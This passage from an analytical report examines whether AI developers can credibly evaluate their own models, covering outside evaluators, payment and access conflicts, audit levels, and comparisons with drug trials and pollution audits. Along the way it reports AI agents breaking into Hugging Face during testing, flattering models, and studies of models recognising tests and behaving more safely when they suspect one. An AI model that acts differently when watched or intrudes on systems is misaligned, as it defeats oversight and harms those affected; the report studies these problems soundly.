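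A contractor made the connection to the internet by mistake, so bringing outsiders into the testing carries its own risks. The delay of up to three months or more is harder to excuse. Anthropic had the records all along but seems to have searched them for break-ins only after a rival's accident. A company has little reason to search old tests for harm that nobody has complained about, especially if finding it would be embarrassing. However, Anthropic did look, and it published what it found.

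Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a good point about Anthropic, but Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed outside verifiers, so he has an interest in the conclusion as well.

### Who can change the rules?

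A capability threshold restrains a developer only if crossing it has consequences. Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate lasted until 24 February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy requires published risk reports and a roadmap of safety work.

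The argument about competitors may be right, but every developer can use it, each citing the others. Anthropic also decided for itself whether the argument justified dropping a burdensome promise, whereas a bank that finds its capital requirement too high has to persuade a regulator to change it. OpenAI reserved a similar option in 2025, when it said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

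California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish any important change to their safety frameworks within 30 days and to give their reasons, but nobody outside the company has to accept those reasons.

### How good are system cards?

Independent reviewers have found that system cards vary a lot between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, assessed seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. One reviewer complained that even these three seldom explained how a particular test related to the risk.

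In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared two model cards from November 2025. Anthropic's ran to 150 pages, while Google's for Gemini 3 Pro was a brief overview. Both mentioned some tests without giving their results. In *GPT 5.5*, written in 2026, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's. These are one blogger's opinions, and a long card is not necessarily candid. Companies can also fairly leave out some results, because details of a biological test could help an attacker.

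Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now", though he considers evaluation results among the best evidence about a model's safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of confidence that an outside audit could provide and places the best current practice at the lowest. At that level, outsiders still depend heavily on what the company tells them.

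A system card is also limited by what the developer knows about its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, said the company had rated the risk of an earlier model acting against people's intentions as "very low", and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins, which some of its models, though not Opus 5, had carried out during tests. Anthropic may not have known about the break-ins when it wrote the card, and the rating may still be right.

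### Results that nobody publishes

The known failures came to light because users noticed the flattery, Hugging Face noticed the intruders, Anthropic searched its records and the press heard about GPT-6.1 Astra. If a developer explained away a worrying result and nobody got hurt or talked to a journalist, outsiders would probably never learn of it. They may also never hear about a dangerous fault that testers found and fixed before launch. Nobody can therefore tell from the published cases how often self-evaluation works.

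Published system and model cards are a biased sample, because companies normally write them only for models they have decided to release. A model that fails badly enough may never get one. Companies have also released some models without one. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later.

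Turner's team could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had its own record of them. No public body keeps a comparable record of AI developers' tests, so nobody can count the tests that system cards leave out in the same way.

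## Does an outside evaluator remove the conflict?

An outside evaluator did not build the model and earns nothing from selling it, so using one avoids the most obvious problem with self-evaluation. But evaluators may depend on the developer for payment, access to the model and permission to publish, and their staff may own shares in the developer or hope to work there. Each of these gives an evaluator some reason to judge the developer leniently.

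### Payment

METR, a non-profit, takes no payment for its risk assessments. CNBC (2026) reports that this included its examination of the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another non-profit. CNBC also reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. An organisation with that much money from other sources can displease a developer without putting its finances at risk.

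METR still benefits from developers, who give it free use of their models and access to unreleased ones. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A fee would probably create a stronger incentive, but refusing fees doesn't remove the incentive altogether.

Other evaluators do take developers' money. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, would come from the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and NPR reports that Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Accenture therefore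 has much the same mix of interests as Andersen had when it was both Enron's auditor and its consultant.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. The signatories may want embedded evaluation work themselves, but their argument is sound, because an evaluator with a large sales partnership could lose far more than its evaluation fee by upsetting the developer. Anthropic had already addressed some of this criticism, saying that the work was urgent, that no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

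### Access

Even a well-funded evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do.

In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the evaluator should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally examine the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results.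 Organisations that adopt AEF-1 also answer questions about their conflicts of interest.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five days and SecureBio got four, so it tested less than it would have liked. Because SecureBio disclosed this, readers can give its findings less weight. But AEF-1 does not bind developers, so an evaluator that considers four days too short can only refuse the work, and the model may then go on sale with no outside test of the danger the evaluator would have examined.

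*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators may also feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to future models. This pressure is hard to measure because a softened report looks much like one that found few problems. Evaluators do not always give in to it. OpenAI's own system card for Astra includes AISI's unflattering results, though a government body has less to lose than a small non-profit.

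*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* looked at 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tests about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that Kenya ran the models itself. The paper found that evaluators who designed the tests without controlling the computers, funding and model access were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts evaluators as independent only if they can repeat and continue their tests without a provider's approval. The definition is still useful, because a developer can easily get rid of an outsider who can test one model but not its successor.

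An outside evaluator who gets access to a model just before release is also too late to prevent harm that the model does in the laboratory, as in the Hugging Face attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

### Permission to publish

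Developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Apollo made an exception in November 2026, when it published the main terms on which it would examine OpenAI's models from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them.

Apollo will publish two reports covering methods, conclusions and limitations, and can list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. These are good terms in an industry where the contract is often secret. They still leave room for disagreement, because the most damaging evidence about a model may also be confidential, and readers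 who cannot see it have to trust both parties' account of why it is missing.

The rule about conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The rule is reasonable because the engineer could be mistaken or revealing a trade secret. If OpenAI refuses to confirm her account, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might never learn that it was a skipped test.

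### Staff with ties to the developer

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked together. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that organisations dedicated to this work employ only a few hundred people. METR disclosed in one of its reports that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably met during their careers.

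An individual evaluator's shares are the easiest of these problems to solve, because she can sell them or leave the project to a colleague. The prospect of a job with the developer is harder to deal with, because she may not have told anyone she wants one, or may not consider it until the developer makes an offer. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends a cooling-off period for people who move in either direction, and OpenAI's agreements with its embedded evaluators cover both cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. A long cooling-off period, however, would keep some of the best-qualified people out of a very small field.

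### Review by a competitor

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried using a competitor as the outside evaluator. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. A competitor has skilled staff, doesn't need the developer's fees, and would benefit if customers thought less of the developer's product.

Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially about how they responded to people who wanted to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted and at recognising their own uncertainty. The models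 did less well against jailbreaks, and their results on scheming, or covertly working against people's intentions, varied from test to test.

A company has a reason to be polite in its report on a rival when that rival is about to report on it. Both companies also benefit if governments believe the industry can police itself. The reports' mild tone might therefore reflect good models, politeness or both, and readers cannot tell which from one exchange. These incentives also make the specific criticisms easier to believe than the praise.

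The exchange also covered only public models. After the tests but before the results were published, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1. Competitors are unlikely to let each other examine secret models for months, and even ordinary access can be withdrawn. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Anthropic's tools earlier that month over a possible breach of its terms of use.

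### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company stops choosing its own auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Originally, each plant chose and paid its auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers made several changes for the rest:

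- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could not withhold it.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Across the pollutants the researchers rechecked, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

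Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The same audit firms often worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that had not hired them. Incompetent auditors or faulty equipment are therefore unlikely to explain the old results.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This modest improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator was most likely to punish them. Accurate audits probably would not have reduced pollution if nobody had acted on them.

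The researchers made their main changes together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. The fixed fee was enough to pay for a proper audit, while plants under the old system often paid too little for one. Random assignment might achieve less without the higher fee or the rechecks. Even a few rechecks can be a strong deterrent. If engineers recheck one reading in five, an auditor who invents ten readings has only an 11% chance that they will miss all of them.

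This is much stronger evidence than the history of bond ratings, because the plants that changed systems were chosen at random. AI evaluators could copy at least the rechecks by having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, if the developer kept that version available.

### Other ways to choose and pay an evaluator

An AI developer could lose control over the choice of evaluator, over the payment or over both. The main proposals differ on this.

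| Arrangement | Advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay into a common fund | An evaluator does not lose its income by upsetting one developer | The industry can still put pressure on the fund as a whole |
| A public body assigns the evaluator | A developer cannot shop around for a lenient one | With so few specialists, the assigned evaluator may lack the right skills |
| A government tests the model | The tester needs no customers | Its budget and priorities depend on politicians |
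| An insurer chooses and pays | The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | It pays only up to the policy's limit and has few past disasters to learn from |

A common fund would not have to be large. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a fairly thorough audit might cost $1 million or more. If six leading companies each had one every year, the total would start at about $6 million, which is less than a tenth of what METR raised in six months. But a fund only solves the problem of payment. If developers could still choose among the evaluators that the fund paid for, strict evaluators might get no work.

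Random assignment would stop this. It would be harder to arrange for a test of biological weapons, which only a handful of organisations can run, than it was in Gujarat, where any competent auditor could measure smoke. A public body could choose at random from a short list for each subject, though some lists would have only one or two names.

Government testers have begun to fill part of this gap. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less. A government can also use secret intelligence about real attackers. But a government that wants its country's companies to win a race may not welcome bad news about them. Public money does not guarantee enough access either, since AISI did not have time to finish all its checks on Astra.

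AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should have to buy liability insurance. An auditor that misses a danger still collects its fee, but an insurer that misses one has to pay the claims. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire strict evaluators and charge careless developers more.

This works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. In the invented example, the model had a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. If its developer's policy paid out at most $1 billion, the insurer would bear a tenth of the harm, just as the developer did before, and would have similarly little reason to worry about the rest. Some insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that they are reluctant to take on this role.

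*Frontier AI Auditing* does not choose between these arrangements because there is little evidence beyond a few studies. That is reasonable, though the Gujarat result is already a better argument for assigning auditors than any argument for letting developers pick them.

### How much an audit can establish

Independence also does little good if the evaluator can't see enough to reach a sound conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of confidence, or "AI Assurance Levels", which the table describes in more detail. The cost estimates are rough, and the authors consider them very uncertain.

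| Level | Duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Careless safety work; a selective choice of good results; basic security failures | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
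| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large secret training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

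At the lowest level, auditors question the model and read some internal documents. At level 2, they interview staff, read samples of the test logs, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one on sale. The logs could show, for example, that engineers had rerun only the failed tests.

Level 3 gives auditors full access to every model and lets them follow major decisions as the company makes them. Level 4 borrows from arms-control inspections. Several teams would inspect buildings at short notice, take some computer chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The paper suggests that governments might need level 4 to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. According to the paper, level 4 was infeasible in January 2026 but might be ready in late 2027 with heavy investment.

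An accurate audit of one product can also mislead readers about the company. A thorough examination of the version of ChatGPT on sale in July 2026 would have revealed little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents ran without the same safeguards. The paper therefore recommends that audits at the higher levels cover the whole organisation.

An audit paid for by the developer is ruled out only at levels 3 and 4. At level 2, the auditor can take the developer's money if it also has other sources of income, discloses its terms and observes cooling-off periods. This compromise is practical because almost no other funding is available yet, but a level 2 audit could have the same weakness as the audits of Gujarat's plants.

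### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with access like an employee's. An evaluator who stays for months can follow a model's training and, if staff are willing to talk, learn about decisions that never appear in a system card.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.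 He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, and he denied leaking any. The researchers wrote in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned that the remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

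OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it did not describe what the researchers had done.

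Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what its staff may show them, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for keeping the details of the dismissals private. But if employees don't know what the three did wrong, they don't know what they can safely tell an evaluator. That could make them more guarded even if the dismissals were fair, especially as California's whistleblower law does not cover reports to evaluators.

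OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- **Apollo** will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It is sending six people for four months.
- **METR** will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
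- **Transluce**, a non-profit research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs and help to find faults in them.

Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This work is useful, but it resembles consulting more than auditing. If Goodfire later audited the same training, it would be reviewing its own work.

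Critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations really seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read employees' Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

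That last rule is the most worrying because an employee with something serious to report would have to tell her employer that she was talking to an evaluator, only weeks after three colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute over such contacts. At Boeing, managers likewise stood between the company's safety engineers and the government's specialists. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. NPR reports that evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees.

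The programme is still a clear improvement on four days with a finished model. It gives some evaluators months to work, along with training data, source code and unreleased models. In this respect it comes close to a level 2 audit, though each organisation has a narrow subject and OpenAI agreed to the list.

### Pledges and laws

OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the accord it signed with five other technology companies at the White House on 29 September. In it, the companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, and the accord does not specify who should pay the evaluator or what the evaluator may see.

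The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that companies that sign it must have independent external evaluations, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta had not. Qualified evaluators are in short supply, so the exception could matter a great deal.

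American lawmakers have mostly turned to "independent verification organisations", private bodies that a government would license to check developers. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills, one setting up a framework for these bodies and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. Connecticut has begun a pilot in which it may approve up to five of them. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

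The FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed body to audit how they manage risk. The body would report to federal officials, so a developer could not keep bad findings to itself. This would go much further than voluntary pledges. But as *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out, the developer would typically still select and pay its auditor. Licensing would reduce the risk of this arrangement only if officials were willing to withdraw licences from auditors that were too lenient.

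OpenAI supports this part of the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the two California bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the companies seem to want to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic answered that it has called for regulation for years. Both may be true, since a company can sincerely want an outside check and still prefer one it chooses.

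In November, California also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet. Unlike an outside evaluator, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over its records.

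## Where do the comparisons with medicine and finance fail for AI?

Much of the case against self-evaluation by AI developers is an argument from analogy, which runs roughly like this:

1. In medicine and finance, organisations that reviewed their own products, or chose and paid their reviewers, tended to get results that suited them.
2. AI developers have the same incentives.
3. Their tests of their own models are therefore probably biased too.
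4. Outside review, advance registration and rules about payment reduced the bias in medicine and finance.
5. The same remedies will therefore work for AI.

The evidence of bias in the older fields is good. German banks gave lower default estimates when the estimates affected their capital requirements, and Gujarat's auditors passed plants that were breaking the law.

The claim about incentives mostly holds for AI, because a launch is worth a great deal to the developer and other people would bear most of the harm from a bad one. But an alarming result can also help advertise a model, as with Astra's skill at hacking, whereas a drug company gains nothing by finding that its drug damages the liver. The bias in tests for dangerous abilities may therefore be smaller than in drug trials, or may occasionally lead developers to overstate the danger. We can still reasonably expect some bias, though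 nobody seems to have measured it for AI safety tests as researchers did for bank loans.

The comparison is weakest when applied to remedies, because those used in medicine and finance may depend on conditions that AI lacks. For example, naming a trial's main measure in advance helps only if people agree on what is worth measuring.

| | Medicine | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of judgement | Benefit on a measure named in advance, weighed against harms | Accounting rules, and whether an error could mislead investors | Mostly thresholds that each developer writes |
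| Object tested | A drug with a fixed formula and dose | Accounts for a period that has ended | A model whose behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards |
| Power to refuse | The FDA can keep a drug off the US market | An auditor can refuse to approve accounts, and a supervisor can reject a bank's model | The developer decides, and no US regulator has to approve a release |
| Examiner's liability | Patients can rarely sue the FDA successfully | Investors can sue auditors, and regulators can fine them | Largely untested in court |
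| Speed of change | Trials take years and the formula stays the same | Accounts appear every quarter or year | Developers can change a model within weeks |

Legal liability is hard to carry over to AI auditing. An auditor who might lose a lawsuit has a reason to be careful, but a small non-profit could never pay for a catastrophe it had failed to predict, and might refuse the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, but somebody would have to establish those practices first.

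### Standards that the developer writes

Financial auditors set a figure for how large an error must be to affect an investor's decision, but AI evaluators have no comparable figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Accountants call the auditor's threshold materiality, and often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. If a company earned €100 million before tax, an auditor using that rule would worry about errors above €5 million. Another auditor might prefer €3 million, but the two would at least know what they disagreed about.

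Engineers in other dangerous industries can calculate risks because they can list most of the ways a machine might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a study published by US nuclear regulators in 1975, which starts from an accident such as damage to a reactor's core, works out which combinations of broken parts and human mistakes could cause it, and assigns a probability to each. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, because people use it in countless ways and its errors are not always visible. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should use "state of the art" methods to model these risks, but the code does not specify those methods, and experts do not agree on what they are.

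Without a shared standard, an outside auditor can check whether a developer respected its own threshold but not whether the threshold was sensible. Even the first check can lead to a dispute. From August to October 2026, METR staff inside Anthropic studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the resulting report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She presented this as her own reading, and another careful reader could easily define "dramatic" differently.

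This difference may shrink, because medicine did not begin with clear standards either. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the United States did not require drugs to be approved before sale until a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and did not require stronger evidence that drugs work until after the thalidomide disaster.

### Products that change, and harm before release

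A good drug trial remains useful for decades because the drug stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update their systems without letting outsiders re-examine them. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, and a proper outside test often takes far longer. The paper suggests that audit findings should state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

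AI tests also quickly become too easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now reach the top of the scale within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. Psychiatrists, by contrast, still score depression on a scale from 1960. Each time a developer replaces a test, it must choose a new pass mark, which is another opportunity for bias.

Timing also weakens medicine's strongest remedy, the FDA's power to refuse approval, when it is applied to AI. That power works for drugs because they do most of their damage after they go on sale. AI models can do damage while their developer is still testing them, as they did to Hugging Face, or while they work for the developer's staff. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running on its most-used internal platform at any one time. The company analysed more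 than a billion of their decisions that month, and its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, but an evaluator who arrived shortly before a launch would have seen none of them.

Medicine has a checkpoint before final approval that fits this problem better. Before a US company first gives a new drug to people, it must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days in case the agency objects. An AI developer could face a similar wait before it uses a new model internally. The comparison with medicine therefore fails mainly for proposals that copy only the final approval.

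### Scarce experts and missing failures

The FDA can recruit from universities and hospitals, where many people have run drug trials. AI companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models, and the companies also hold much of the evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence must come from inside companies. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its data matter, but METR also needed access to the company to study this question.

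Like AI evaluators, bank supervisors and the FAA knew less than the companies they oversaw, so the difference is one of degree. But they had a legal right to the information, whereas an AI evaluator usually has to negotiate for it.

The lack of failure statistics is harder to overcome. Thousands of German borrowers later defaulted, which let researchers show that their banks had been too optimistic. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that many risks from AI cannot be observed today but might become important soon. By the time people understand these risks well, the danger could already be too great.

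Suppose a developer says that each release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, when the true figure is 4%. The chance of five releases without a disaster is about 90% at the claimed rate and 82% at the true rate, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from five safe releases about whether to believe the estimate. Testing can help with smaller, more frequent failures, but the number of tests needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, a tester would need to see about three million tasks without one, and the tasks would have to resemble real use.

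### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can detect clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible story or a fake company's empty file system, and these may affect its behaviour. In medicine and finance, the drug or ledger does not change because it is being examined, although patients and accountants may behave differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models can spot a test. The researchers collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use.

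The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American companies did better than that company's older ones. Some of this performance may come from recognising the type of task, because the tests included many short questions and the real records included many coding sessions. The study also measured only what models can do when asked, not whether they do it unprompted.

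AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a well-known programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

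It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes some of the best evidence, an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its suspicions that it was being tested. In some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, which suggests the suspicions had been making it look safer than it was.

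*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, offers weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it seemed to suspect a test, compared with 39% when it did not. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and the model recognised half of all tests but never suspected one in real use, testers would measure an unsafe rate of about 32%, while the rate in real use would be 39%. But suspicion may not be the cause, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may both look most like tests and be the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case a model noted that it was probably in a test where the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway.

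Test recognition does not make every safety result worthless, but it adds an error whose size and direction evaluators often cannot estimate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which awareness of a test changed behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same after saying they were in a test. A model could even look worse if it recognises a test and takes risks because it expects no real consequences.

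In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Independent researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. An honest developer or outside evaluator could therefore publish a false pass.

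Independence still helps a little. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A developer with a launch date would find it much harder to decline. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that evaluators make narrower claims when a model may have recognised a test. For example, they could report that the model behaved well under the test conditions without concluding that it will do so in use, though a developer has an obvious reason to prefer the broader claim.

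Evaluators can also try to make tests more realistic, but this may get harder. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they think nobody is watching.

### Models that grade models

Developers often use AI models to grade the answers in their tests, because there are too many for people to read. Sometimes the grader is the same model that wrote the answers, or a closely related one, so the product is used in its own evaluation.

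Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out, is an unusual example because Anthropic used its own models, including Claude, to make the ratings. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

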